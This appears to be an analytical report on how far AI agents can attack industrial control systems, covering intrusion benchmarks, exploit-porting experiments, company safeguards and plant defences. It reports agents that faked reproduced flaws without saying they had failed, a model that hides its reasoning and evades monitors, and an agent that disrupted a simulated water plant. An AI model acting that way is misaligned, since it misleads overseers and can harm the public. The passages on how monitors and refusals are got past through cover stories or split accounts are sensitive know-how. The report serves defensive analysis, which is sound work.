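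Anthropic's Claude Mythos came first with 80, the average of its scores for intrusion (86) and finding flaws (74). Grok-4.5 was second with 49, and Qwen3-Coder came last with 4. Models with the same average could still differ in ways that would matter to a victim. Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 both scored 38, but only Muse Spark gained control of the network.

With a stolen password, Mythos gained administrator control in every attempt, and it was the only model to gain it without one. Three other models also gained administrator control, so they must have needed the password. Of the 18 models, 17 at least got into the network.

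Booz Allen based the scores on network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors, not on the models' own accounts. This is a strength, because those accounts can include successes that did not happen. The company calls the network "defended", but its report does not describe any security staff trying to remove the models.

The test included no industrial equipment. Its final stage was control of the office network, which is roughly where an attacker's work on the control system begins. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can gain access and do some of the reconnaissance, but not that it understands the industrial process or can tailor an attack to a plant.

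The ranking also goes out of date quickly. Booz Allen soon reissued the report with revised rankings, and by 28 October it had extended the index to 30 models (Booz Allen, 2026). Claude Opus 5 ranked first, gaining full control in every attempt, with and without a password. Three models had now reached what the company calls autonomous frontier capability. The highest intrusion score for a Chinese model had risen from 47 to 70, compared with 86 for the best American model. The Chinese model that scored 70, GLM-5.3-Flash, can run on a user's own computer, where its developer can't monitor it.

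### What the software around a model adds

Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th in the first ranking, with a score of 13. Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness, software that connects a model to hacking tools, keeps a memory of its work and feeds back results so the model can recover from mistakes. With the harness, Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* overstates this result by describing it as closing a gap of 67 points. The gap has two halves, and Sonnet 5 had scored zero on one of them, finding flaws. Booz Allen published no new score for the model and harness together, and a harness that helps a model persist through an intrusion won't necessarily help it understand difficult code. The result better supports a narrower claim, that good software can make up for a weaker model during an intrusion.

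Even the narrower claim affects how to interpret the equipment tests. If the models in the laboratory had a strong harness, the engineers who built it deserve part of the credit for the 16 minutes, as did the people at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory who prepared tools for Claude in advance. An attacker would need a comparable harness to match that result. If the models had no harness, an attacker with one might do better.

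A harness, the supporting software around a model, may not be hard to get. Booz Allen found that a relatively simple one was enough to help less capable models gain full control, and the open-source hacking agent ARTEX is already free to download. Booz Allen had not tested Chinese or open-weight models with an optimised harness, so their scores in the first ranking probably understate what an attacker could do with them.

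### A genuine flaw in a large library

Booz Allen scored the models' ability to find flaws using two compiled programs. One was small and contained a flaw that the testers had planted. The other was a large software library in real use, with a subtle, previously undisclosed flaw.

The models had little trouble with the planted flaw. On the genuine one, "every one of nine frontier API models scored zero" (API models are those the testers used through the developers' online services). One model analysed the right component but wrongly judged it safe. Yet the same paragraph of the report says that Anthropic's leading models identified the flaw and that Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it.

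The Next Web noticed the conflict and suggested that the zero applies to the scoring, not to every attempt. Or the nine models may have been a separate group that did not include Anthropic's best. The ranking also gives eight of the 18 models a zero for finding flaws, although the report says models of every kind scored near the top on the planted flaw. That claim may cover only some of the models. The safest reading is that most models missed a flaw that at least one could find and exploit.

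Booz Allen takes the result as a sign that defenders still have time. This is only partly reassuring for control systems. Triton's makers needed a flaw that the manufacturer did not know about, but the attackers who stopped American water pumps in 2026 mostly needed an exposed controller. In Alspach (2026), *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, former CISA official Doc McConnell says that much of what attackers have done to OT "does not require anything particularly novel". McConnell thinks AI mainly lets attackers carry out ordinary attacks faster and in greater numbers.

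The gap may also be closing. Booz Allen's October update reports that Claude Opus 5 set a new high for finding flaws in real-world software.

### Ten models write attack plans

Sabin reports that researchers at the security company Frenos gave ten models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach specific objectives. In 2,520 of the study's nearly 17,000 tests, the models tried to construct a complete attack plan.

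| Models | Share of complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The three best | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos placed at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made 252, enough to rule out luck as the explanation for the larger gaps between models. The ranking is still strange, because three models that the researchers considered frontier models did worse than one that anyone can download.

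Refusals might explain the frontier models' low scores in Frenos's test. In Booz Allen's test, an OpenAI model refused a task involving stealth, while a version tuned for security work carried out the same task. If some of Frenos's frontier models refused to plan an attack on a water plant, their low scores reflect their safeguards as well as their ability. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check this by repeating the test on them.

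The meaning of the 90% figure depends on how Frenos graded the plans, which Sabin's article does not explain. If graders compared each plan with a known route through the network, a success would show that the model can find a route when it has the necessary facts. If an expert judged whether each plan looked sound, a plan could pass despite an error that would make it fail in practice. The most demanding method would be to carry out each plan on a test network, but Sabin mentions no attempt to do this with any of the plans.

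Small errors add up over a long plan. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 95% chance of working as written, the whole plan works about 60% of the time. An agent that can adapt when a step fails, as the models in Booz Allen's laboratory did, would complete some of the plans that would otherwise fail, but a person following the written plan with no knowledge of control systems might not.

The models also began with information about their targets, so part of the reconnaissance was already done. At Monterrey, by contrast, Claude had to discover that the gateway existed. Frenos's test is more relevant to an intruder who has already copied a plant's documents and is deciding how to use them.

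Harry Thomas, the company's co-founder and technology chief, told Sabin that the researchers used a fairly simple setup and that a more capable harness could have improved the results. The experience with Claude Sonnet makes this plausible. Thomas also argued that an AI inside an industrial network could map it without the time limits people face.

### Whether unfamiliar equipment still protects a plant

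Both studies cast doubt on the idea that industrial equipment is protected because much of it is too specialised for most hackers to find it worth learning about. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach that there might be only 12 examples of a given system in the world. Studying one for a single attack used to be not worthwhile, but Wieczorek says it now takes "$3 and three minutes with an LLM".

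The figure is an illustration, not a measurement, but it is in the same range as Claroty's test on refrigeration equipment, which took 28 minutes and cost $6. Thomas similarly told Alspach that AI gives hackers knowledge they might once have needed to get from an engineer who knew the system.

That argument is convincing for knowledge about a type of equipment, which manuals and software updates contain, but less so for the condition of a particular plant. The models in Booz Allen's laboratory coped with unfamiliar systems, which supports the claim about equipment but doesn't show that they could have predicted how a large plant would respond.

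### Two sellers of security and the outside checks on them

Both companies profit from concern about attacks on control systems. Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises the firm's security assessments and its three OT laboratories. Booz Allen launched the Cyber Weapon Index alongside its product Guile, which tries to disrupt AI attackers by controlling what they see and trust. In the same announcement, Booz Allen (2026) said that such methods had cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95% in its own tests. The Next Web pointed out that nobody had independently verified this figure and that it helps sell the product.

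Frenos has an even closer interest in the subject of its study. CIO Influence describes the company's main product as a platform that uses AI to simulate break-ins on OT networks. In the study, models plan attacks that nobody carries out. This resembles what Frenos sells, so the company benefits if customers believe such plans are realistic.

This is a reason to want outside confirmation of the results, but not to dismiss them. The index is easier to check than the Frenos study because Booz Allen named the models and explained the scoring. No outside laboratory is known to have repeated the equipment tests or the planning study.

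The nearest independent evidence comes from AISI, which sells no security products. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on its simulated office and industrial networks. Newer models and models with more computing power got further. These results, and the later three completions of Cooling Tower in ten attempts, support Booz Allen's finding that agents can reach control systems without human help, but not its perfect success rate.

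### Planning, moving and damaging

An "attack" by an agent can mean planning one on paper, making a machine move, or causing damage that the plant's safety limits would otherwise prevent. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

| Achievement | For the water tank | Best public evidence for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Planning an attack | Writing down how to reach the PLC and keep the pump on | Three models succeeded about 90% of the time in the Frenos study |
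| Moving a machine | Making the real pump start | Models met every objective in Booz Allen's eight scenarios |
| Causing damage despite the safety limits | Making the tank overflow although it has a float switch | No confirmed case on physical equipment |

Moving a machine is much easier than damaging it because machines are built to move. A PLC that starts a pump on command is working normally, whoever sent the command. To damage the equipment, an attacker usually has to push it beyond its limits and keep it there while automatic shutdowns, mechanical devices and staff act to prevent damage.

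The experiment by Zhou and colleagues falls between the second and third achievements, because the agents had to sustain a harmful condition, but only in simulated plants. The agents often changed the process without sustaining a harmful condition, so an agent that can move a machine may still be some way from being able to harm one.

A laboratory also has good reasons not to let an agent wreck its equipment. Few people have let agents try, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that agents can't cause such damage. A proper test would need expendable machines fitted with the protections a real plant would have. The testers would record whether the machine moved and whether those protections acted in time.

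Two cases come close to showing that AI can damage an industrial process, but neither is conclusive. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a Forescout experiment in which work with Claude left a PLC unusable. This damaged the controller but not the process it would control. A plant that loses a PLC may stop, but its relief valves still open. In the May 2026 attack on an Israeli food plant, intruders destroyed the compressors, but the evidence that AI took part is mainly how fast they worked.

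Kaspersky expects AI to give attackers more of the process knowledge they lack. According to Help Net Security, the company believes that industrial firms are taking their OT problems to public models, and that the expertise building up there will eventually help attackers. This could happen only if developers train new models on those conversations.

An attacker who can operate machines can also damage them by luck. Suppose that one float switch in 50 is stuck. An agent that keeps the pump running in 100 towns with tanks like the invented one will make about two of them overflow if nobody notices for four hours. The agent doesn't need to know that float switches exist. It can't choose which two towns flood, so the method would be useless for an operation like Stuxnet, but it might be enough for a vandal.

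## Moving an exploit from one controller to another

The models in Booz Allen's laboratory moved equipment within minutes, but the published results don't show how much work it takes to fit an attack to a particular device. In September 2026 Forescout, whose decoy water plant TwoNet had attacked a year earlier, measured one kind of tailoring by asking Claude to port an exploit from one PLC to a similar one. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in a device's software to make the device do something its owner hasn't allowed. Porting means adapting the exploit to a different PLC, which may have the same flaw but differ in the details the exploit depends on.

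### What the researchers gave Claude

In earlier research, Forescout had found the flaw and written a working exploit for one controller from the German manufacturer WAGO. The researchers gave Claude that exploit, the firmware of a second WAGO controller and a physical unit to test on. Claude could run standard analysis programs and send its attempts to the controller. It did not have the firmware's source code and couldn't observe the controller's internal workings, so it had to use crashes and replies to infer what had gone wrong.

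| Stage | Model | Result | Recorded effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the flaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Crashed the controller, after a failed session | Not reported |
| Making the controller run the researchers' code | Sonnet 4.6, then Claude Opus 4.6 | Succeeded with a researcher's help | 8 hours 32 minutes and $535.74 for the final stage |
| Writing two harmless demonstrations | Opus 4.6 | Both worked | 12 minutes |
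| Extending the exploit into lasting remote control | Opus 4.6 | Destroyed the controller | Not reported |

When the researchers first asked Claude to find the flaw, it identified a different one, which may be new. A later session misread the firmware and produced an exploit that didn't work, but its notes helped the next session. Claude then crashed the controller. Crashing a PLC may be enough for an attacker who only wants to interrupt a process.

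Getting the controller to run chosen code took much longer. Claude followed false leads and studied unrelated parts of the firmware, and several sessions filled the context window, which limits how much text the model can process at once. The researchers switched to Opus 4.6, which had a context window five times as large. They also told it to ask for help when it was unsure and showed it which part of the firmware to examine. Claude and a researcher then analysed the firmware together until Claude found why its attempts kept failing. Within 12 minutes of the first success, it had two programs that made the controller send a harmless message over the network.

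Claude did most of the technical work and a person corrected it, so the experiment was AI-executed by the definitions used here. But Daniel dos Santos, who leads the research team, told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude "needed the researcher's help to focus on what to exploit and how". An attacker who couldn't give that help might have got no further than the crash.

### What the time and the cost leave out

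The 8 hours and 32 minutes cover one session, which the researchers spread over several days. The figure excludes the earlier sessions with Sonnet and does not measure how many hours the researcher worked.

The $535.74 cost is also hard to interpret. Forescout reports that the session used 1.3 million output tokens and only 2,600 input tokens. An earlier Forescout benchmark prices Opus 4.6 at up to $25 per million output tokens, so the output would have cost about $32.50, or 6% of the bill. The rest probably paid for Claude to reread its long record of the work at each step. If so, an attacker who organised the session better might pay much less.

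Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have ported the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and without losing the controller. This is an informed guess, since no researcher ported it without AI for comparison. The guess is credible because Forescout wrote the original exploit and has little commercial reason to play down what AI can do for attackers.

At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, $535.74 pays for about 5.4 hours of an expert's time. If the researcher also spent three hours helping Claude, working alone would have been cheaper as long as it took less than about 8.4 hours. This comparison applies only to someone who could do the job alone. A person without that skill gains more from a capable model but can't point out its mistakes.

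Forescout thinks the larger danger is that agents could port exploits to many controllers at once. How many they could port depends on how much help each new model of controller needs from an expert. An expert working 40 hours a week can handle 20 models a week if each takes two hours, or 200 if each takes 12 minutes, however many agents are running. The expert's hours would therefore limit a large campaign more than the $535.74 would.

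### Whether the need for experts will fall

Forescout expects later models to need less help, based partly on its own benchmark. In 2025 it tested 50 models, and 93% failed to develop a working exploit. In 2026 it tested eight. Four wrote a simple exploit without help, and two, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, also wrote a harder one.

This overstates the improvement, because most of the 2026 models were updated versions of the previous year's best or had done well elsewhere. The models could also run programs themselves in 2026, whereas in 2025 a person carried out their instructions. GPT-5.3-Codex, one of the models that produced no exploit, refused the task. The benchmark still helps in interpreting the WAGO experiment, because Opus 4.6 took part in both. The model solved the practice exercises alone but needed repeated correction on the controller, so its success on small programs with available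 source code poorly predicted its performance on a closed device.

Opus 4.6 was also behind the best models by the time Forescout published. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described it as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos could crash Windows using 18 of 21 known flaws in its core and built eight working exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. Crashing the target was again easier than controlling it, but Mythos managed to take control several times.

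An agent can practise more easily on Windows, because it can restore a crashed copy and try again. Anthropic still expects the same progress to harm control systems. SecurityWeek quotes its warning that devices whose owners patch them slowly will become more exposed as the cost of turning a published fix into an attack falls "toward zero". Many plants can install updates only during scheduled maintenance, so an exploit for an old flaw may remain useful for years.

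Other experiments suggest that progress will be slower on embedded devices, the small computers built into equipment. *ReproBench* (He, Wu et al., 2026) gave five models only the public identifiers of 30 known flaws in internet-connected devices. The models had to find the right firmware, get it running on an ordinary computer and trigger the flaw, with three attempts at each flaw. Only eight of the 150 combinations of model and flaw (5.3%) succeeded. Sonnet 4.6, the model Forescout had started with, reproduced one of the 30 flaws, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did best with five.

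In 45.3% of the 450 runs, the agent built an imitation of the flaw instead of triggering it in the real firmware. He et al. found that agents tended to do this when the firmware was hard to run, and did not report that they had failed. An inexperienced attacker could easily mistake the imitation for a working exploit.

An attacker with the actual controller would avoid part of this problem, because they could run the exploit and see whether it worked. Forescout's researchers had the controller, its firmware and an existing exploit to copy, so they had already done much of the work that the agents in *ReproBench* failed at. The low success rate in *ReproBench* therefore doesn't contradict the researchers' forecast, but it does suggest that "port this exploit" is a much easier request than "attack this device".

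*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), a security study that used agents to look for new flaws in firmware, reports two of the same difficulties as Forescout. One agent recognised that a finding was wrong only after a person prompted it to keep checking, and the agents ran short of working space. In response, the researchers had the agent write separate instructions for different parts of the firmware, much as human specialists divide the work. Like Booz Allen's harness, such additions around a model may replace some of the help it needs from an expert.

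Nobody seems to have repeated Forescout's experiment with a newer model and published the results. The forecast is probably right that the need for help is falling, since Mythos got much further on a related task, but nobody has measured how fast. A useful repeat would use the same two controllers and count the researcher's corrections as well as the model's hours. A newer model's results could differ greatly from the original's. When Zhou and colleagues gave five models the same tools and four PLCs, GPT-5.5 achieved a sustained harmful effect in 38 of 48 runs, while the next best model did so in 15.

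### How Claude destroyed the controller

After the two demonstrations, Forescout's researchers opened a new session and asked Claude to turn the exploit into a tool for controlling the PLC remotely over time. Claude wrote increasingly complex programs and tested them on the device, and one of them permanently damaged it.

Claude was following instructions, and neither it nor the researchers meant to break anything. An attack can therefore cause physical loss that nobody intended. A spy who only wants lasting access to a utility might destroy the PLC that runs a pump, and the utility couldn't tell that this was an accident. Recovery could also take longer than after some deliberate attacks. Staff in Braham, Minnesota, restarted their water plant in 90 minutes because they could reload a saved program. A permanently disabled controller can't accept one, so a utility without a spare would have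 to run the equipment by hand until a replacement arrived.

Losing the controller may end the operation for an attacker who wants a precise effect. Suppose that each trial on a live controller has a 2% chance of destroying it and that the attacker needs 30 trials. The chance that the controller survives them all is 0.98^30, or about 55%. The attacker can reduce this risk by running the trials on a purchased controller of the same model, but Triton's failures showed that this doesn't remove it.

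Forescout thinks the more immediate danger comes from authorized agents. A company might ask one to test its defences or update a controller, and the agent might make a mistake on running equipment.

### A small test on a simulated water plant

*Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a student project by Ho at Stanford University, examined this danger. Ho had four small models carry out penetration tests, which are authorised break-ins meant to find weaknesses. One target was a simulated water treatment plant. Each agent had 30 minutes and rules about what it was allowed to do. Every 20 seconds, a program checked whether the plant was working and its chemical levels were safe.

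| Model | Known flaws found, out of 10 | Checks the plant passed | Unsafe changes to the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 8 | 17% | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 100% | 0 |

Only one of the four models found most of the flaws, and it was also the only one that disrupted the plant. The other three may have avoided disruption mainly because they accomplished so little, so their results are weak evidence of caution.

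The pattern could also be due to chance. Ho ran each model once on the plant, and a single bad change early in Haiku's run might account for most of the failed checks. On the project's other target, a business website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found the most flaws without interrupting the service, although it repeatedly opened sensitive records. Ho presents the project as a pilot and says that model costs ruled out newer models and repeated runs. The project's main value for control systems is its method, because a test that counted only the flaws found would have ranked Haiku first and missed the damage.

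### Controlling the device and knowing the process

Before destroying the WAGO controller, Claude got no further than making it send harmless messages. The task involved no pump or valve, so Claude didn't have to find out what the controller did in a plant or how to cause damage with it. A ported exploit may work on every controller of the same model and firmware, whether it runs a pump, a bakery oven or a car park gate, but an attacker still needs to know the site to work out what they can do with each one.

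Most attackers have also managed without such an exploit. Forescout notes that several well-known attacks used the controllers' legitimate engineering functions. Tenable's *OT:Icefall research from Forescout explores insecure by design state of operational technology* points out that Industroyer and Triton relied on design weaknesses in industrial equipment, such as poor checks on who is sending a command. Porting an exploit is a laborious way to reach a controller as long as thousands are exposed with factory passwords.

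An exploit can still let an attacker do things that a password may not. In 2023 Forescout demonstrated an attack on a movable bridge that passed through several connected controllers, one of them from the same WAGO family. Forescout's *Deep lateral movement in OT networks* describes how an attacker can use one compromised controller to reach others behind it. According to SecurityWeek, the company considered the bridge attack very difficult for someone who controlled only the supervisory system. The attack took the team a great deal of expertise, and at the time they advised most owners not to make such attacks a high priority, but they now want owners to reconsider.

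Attackers have shown little sign of wanting this ability. *Industrial Ouroboros* (2025), a study of the technique, found that past intruders had moved to a PLC but not onward from it, and that evidence of movement between controllers was scarce. They may have avoided it because it was too much work, in which case exploits that took less work could change their behaviour. Or they may have had no need for it.

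The experiment by Zhou and colleagues separates control of a device from knowledge of the process better than Forescout's does. Their agents used no exploit and changed values through the controllers' ordinary interfaces. On four physical PLCs, each using a different protocol, the agents reached the process in 137 of 240 runs. With a simulated PLC and one common protocol, they reached it in all 60 runs, but they were no better at causing lasting harm once they had reached it. They succeeded in 50% of those runs, compared with 55% of the runs that reached the process on the physical PLCs.

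More information about the process did help the agents. In 90 matched runs, the researchers let them see additional measurements and the state of the control loop. Among the runs that reached the process, the share that ended in sustained harm rose from 44% to 64%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents can now work out some of what attackers used to need to know in advance. Their agents did this by changing values and watching what happened. The processes were simulated, and the researchers could reset them after every run.

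## What would still prevent harm if a model's refusals failed

The researchers who tested agents on PLCs had permission. An attacker who wants an agent's help must first get past an AI company's safeguards, unless they run the model themselves, and then past the plant's own protections. These barriers range from the model's refusal to a float switch on a tank, and most still work after an earlier one fails.

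### What the AI companies block and watch

When Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model, it listed the hacking tasks that the model's classifiers, separate AI systems that check how people use the model, should block. Anthropic prohibits digital sabotage of physical processes outright, including those in power, water, oil and gas, transport and medical devices. It also blocks security assessments of industrial control systems. Professional testers do this work legitimately, but Anthropic intends to keep blocking it until it can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

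Under these rules, Fable 5 should refuse the kind of password guessing that Claude carried out at Monterrey. It might still explain what an unfamiliar gateway is for, because network administrators also ask questions like that.

Anthropic also trains the model to refuse, controls who gets access and monitors how it is used. An October 2024 plan on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the monitoring could work. A small, cheap model would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one, and people would decide the cases that need judgement. Anthropic wrote the plan mainly to address chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the same method can be used to detect hacking.

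According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from people the company has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI also monitors every session in which Astra uses tools, mainly to catch misconduct by the model itself. Such monitoring may be getting harder because Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI told it to.

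A company can also keep its strongest model from the public. Digital Watch's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity programme for critical infrastructure* reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing, then announced access for about 150 more in over 15 countries. The new group includes power and water organisations, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*, although Anthropic did not name them.

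Restricted release gives defenders a head start, but plants may be too slow to use it. AISI found that open-weight models are four to seven months behind. If that gap holds and each plant can install updates only during a yearly shutdown, with shutdowns spread evenly through the year, between 33% and 58% of plants would reach a shutdown before an open-weight model caught up. Even this assumes that the manufacturer has a fix ready on the first day. ERP Today reports that Anthropic thinks the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to disclosing, verifying and patching them.

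### The companies' cyber thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. Industry guidance in Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suggests starting with the worst outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. The thresholds for dangerous abilities are more general.

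OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has one, called "Cyber uplift level 1". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for hacking.

| Framework | Cyber threshold | Whether it names critical infrastructure |
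|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, the model develops exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Not in those words, but it refers to "critical systems" and gives industrial systems as a possible target |
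| Google | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | No |
| Anthropic | None in this policy | No |

Anthropic is the only one of the three companies with no cyber threshold in its main policy. It covers hacking in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a legal requirement and which it says sorts models into tiers by their abilities, including cyber offence. But Anthropic also has the most explicit rule about industrial plants of the three, in the list of what its classifiers block.

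The thresholds fit the attacks of 2026 poorly. OpenAI's thresholds refer to well-defended targets, while the American water utilities had left controllers exposed to the internet. OpenAI also defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and no attack described so far comes close to that. The mismatch is less serious because a model that crosses the threshold gets safeguards that also block smaller attacks, and OpenAI says its safeguards cover many lesser harms. But a weaker model that could help a vandal sabotage a pump station might never cross the threshold.

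Google recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of a model that reaches its cyber threshold, partly because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the harm from a stolen model. This reasoning also suits office networks better than industrial plants, because a utility that updates its controllers once a year adapts slowly.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at Critical, the upper level of its framework. It released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt development at this level until it has specified adequate protections. OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Such a threshold therefore determines how a company must protect a model and may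 delay its release, but does not keep it off the market.

### Why refusals may matter less for control systems

An engineer who has lost the password to an old PLC, a tester hired by the utility and a saboteur may all ask a model for the same thing. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference lies in who is doing the work and on whose authority, which a model can't learn from the request. Checking customers' identities helps because the company then judges the person as well as the task. The check fails if an attacker uses an access key stolen from a verified customer.

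If one company refuses an attacker, the attacker can also turn to an open-weight model. The best of these in the Frenos study planned attacks better than some frontier models.

Many attacks also need so little skill that a refusal barely hinders the attacker. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model past its safeguards) runs from 0 to 4, and a jailbreak scores 0 if it gives the attacker nothing beyond the tools they already have. Help with a factory password on an exposed PLC might well score 0, even though attacks about that simple reduced water pressure in several US states in July. The low score would be reasonable, since blocking the jailbreak would not have protected those towns.

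These arguments are strong for crude attacks but weaker for an attacker who needs the best available model for weeks, as someone tailoring an attack to a refinery might.

### How many chances a provider has to notice

A long operation sends many requests to the model, and the provider can examine each one. If the provider flags a harmful request with probability q, and the flags are independent of one another, the chance of at least one flag in n requests is

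P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 0.5%, a provider misses 199 of every 200 harmful requests, yet it will very probably notice a long operation.

| Requests in the operation | Chance of at least one flag |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

A vandal who asks how to log in to one exposed controller would be at the top of the table, and the Monterrey attacker, whose campaign ran to thousands of commands, would be near the bottom. Provider monitoring is therefore most useful against the long, tailored operations that could do the worst damage.

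*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, makes a related argument about many attackers instead of many requests. It argues that hacking is a relatively low-stakes misuse as long as people reach the model through the company's own service. The company will probably notice small-scale misuse before anyone attempts it on a large scale, and can then withdraw the model. This argument holds only if the early misuse leaves evidence and someone reads it.

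The 99.3% is too high for most real operations because flags are not independent. If an attacker convincingly claims to be a hired tester, the claim may make every later request look innocent too. Suppose that half of all attackers have a story good enough that the monitor flags none of their requests, and that it flags 1% of the other half's requests. The average flag rate is still 0.5%, but the chance of catching a randomly chosen attacker with 1,000 requests falls to 50%, and more requests would hardly raise it.

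The provider also has to act on the monitor's flags. If the monitor wrongly flags one innocent request in 1,000, an honest engineer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. The provider can't ban everyone who is flagged once, so it has to look for patterns. An attacker can make a pattern harder to see by splitting the work among several accounts.

A flag must also lead to action quickly if it is to prevent harm. With q at 0.5%, the first flag comes after 200 requests on average. An agent that sends a request every ten seconds reaches that point in 33 minutes and finishes all 1,000 requests in under three hours. An automatic block at the first flag would, on average, leave four-fifths of the work undone. A reviewer who read the flag the next morning could only help the victim investigate.

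When an attacker runs a model privately, the developer receives none of the requests, so q is 0 and the formula puts the developer's chance of noticing at 0 for any n. The victim may still see the intruder, but the outcome then depends entirely on the plant.

### Removing the way in

Taking a controller off the internet stops an outside attacker from connecting to it directly, whatever model they use and however fast it can guess passwords. The August advisory on Siemens controllers from the NSA and its partners recommends that owners start with an inventory, because they may not know what they have exposed. They are particularly likely not to know if a contractor maintains the equipment and has its own remote connection.

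The next barrier is separation between the office network and the control network. The agencies recommend a buffer zone between the two, and one-way gateways where the plant only needs to send data out. Managers can see production figures through a one-way gateway, but nobody can send a command back through it.

Owners often think their networks are better separated than they are. Insane Cyber's *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes* calls complete isolation mostly a myth. The company, which monitors industrial networks, has found maintenance links that suppliers sold as one-way but that carried traffic in both directions. The smaller Polish heat and power plant was reachable through a mobile network that was supposed to be private. A fast agent would be good at finding such mistakes, so flawed separation may only delay an attacker.

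Monitoring inside the plant is meant to catch attackers who get in. The agencies suggest looking for connections from unexpected countries, activity outside working hours and controller changes without a work order. They also recommend comparing the software on each controller with a trusted copy. Such alerts would have been useful at Petro Rabigh, where the intruders spent at least a year preparing, but much less useful against the models in Booz Allen's laboratory, which reached the control network in 16 minutes.

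The plant could respond automatically, for instance by cutting off any computer that sends an unauthorised change. But a false alarm would interrupt the engineers, and cutting off the wrong device could stop the process. Automatic disconnection is safer at the boundary with the office network, provided the plant can run without the office for a while.

### Manual control and physical limits

Once a harmful command reaches the equipment, people can take over by hand, as they did in Ukraine and Minnesota. Whether they act in time depends on how fast the process moves and how many sites need them at once. For example, a city might have 16 sewer lift stations and four workers, each of whom needs 30 minutes to reach a station and start its pump. If an attacker disables all the pumps at once, the crew needs two hours to restart them. If a station overflows after 90 minutes without its pump, the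 last four stations overflow. The crew could keep up if the attacker disabled one station every half hour. The owner can reduce the risk of overflow by training more people or giving the stations more storage.

A mechanical limit, such as a relief valve or the float switch in the invented water tank, works at the same speed whoever gives the command, but it can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a float switch sticks once in 50 years on average. It will be stuck about 1% of the time if staff test it every year, and about 9% of the time if they test it every ten years. Testing every year instead of every ten therefore makes an overflow from a malicious command roughly nine times less likely, and staff don't need to know anything about hacking to do the test.

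Cyber-informed engineering applies the same idea to the design of the whole process. Engineers list the outcomes they cannot accept, assume that an intruder can send any command, and change the equipment until no command can cause those outcomes. The water tank's pump adds at most 20 cubic metres an hour, so an overflow pipe that can drain that much prevents a flood even if the float switch is stuck and the town is using no water.

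A harder case is an overdose of a treatment chemical. The town uses 240 cubic metres of water a day. If the plant keeps a month's supply of chlorine connected to the dosing pump, an intruder could in principle send all of it into the 60 cubic metres in the tank, at 120 times the normal concentration. If a worker instead fills a small container each morning with one day's supply, an intruder could add at most that day's chlorine at once, at four times the normal concentration. The engineers would still have to check that this concentration is safe. If it is, an intruder can't use the pump to cause a dangerous overdose, however well the attacker or the model understands water treatment.

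The approach is attractive mainly because it works regardless of what the attacker knows, which matters now that agents can work out part of a process by experiment. But somebody has to fill the container every day, and rebuilding an old plant costs money. The approach also removes only outcomes that the engineers thought of, and not all of those. For example, a breaker has to open on command, so whoever controls it can cut off the customers behind it. A good design can still keep the blackout from damaging equipment that would take months to replace.

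| Barrier | Does it depend on the attacker being slow? |
|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | No, though a fast attacker can try more ways around it |
| Monitoring by the AI company | Yes, if a person has to act on the flag |
| No connection to the internet | No |
| Separate networks | No if the separation is complete, otherwise partly |
| Monitoring at the plant | Yes |
| Manual operation | Partly: it depends on how fast the process moves and how many sites fail together |
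| Mechanical limits | No |
| Cyber-informed engineering | No |

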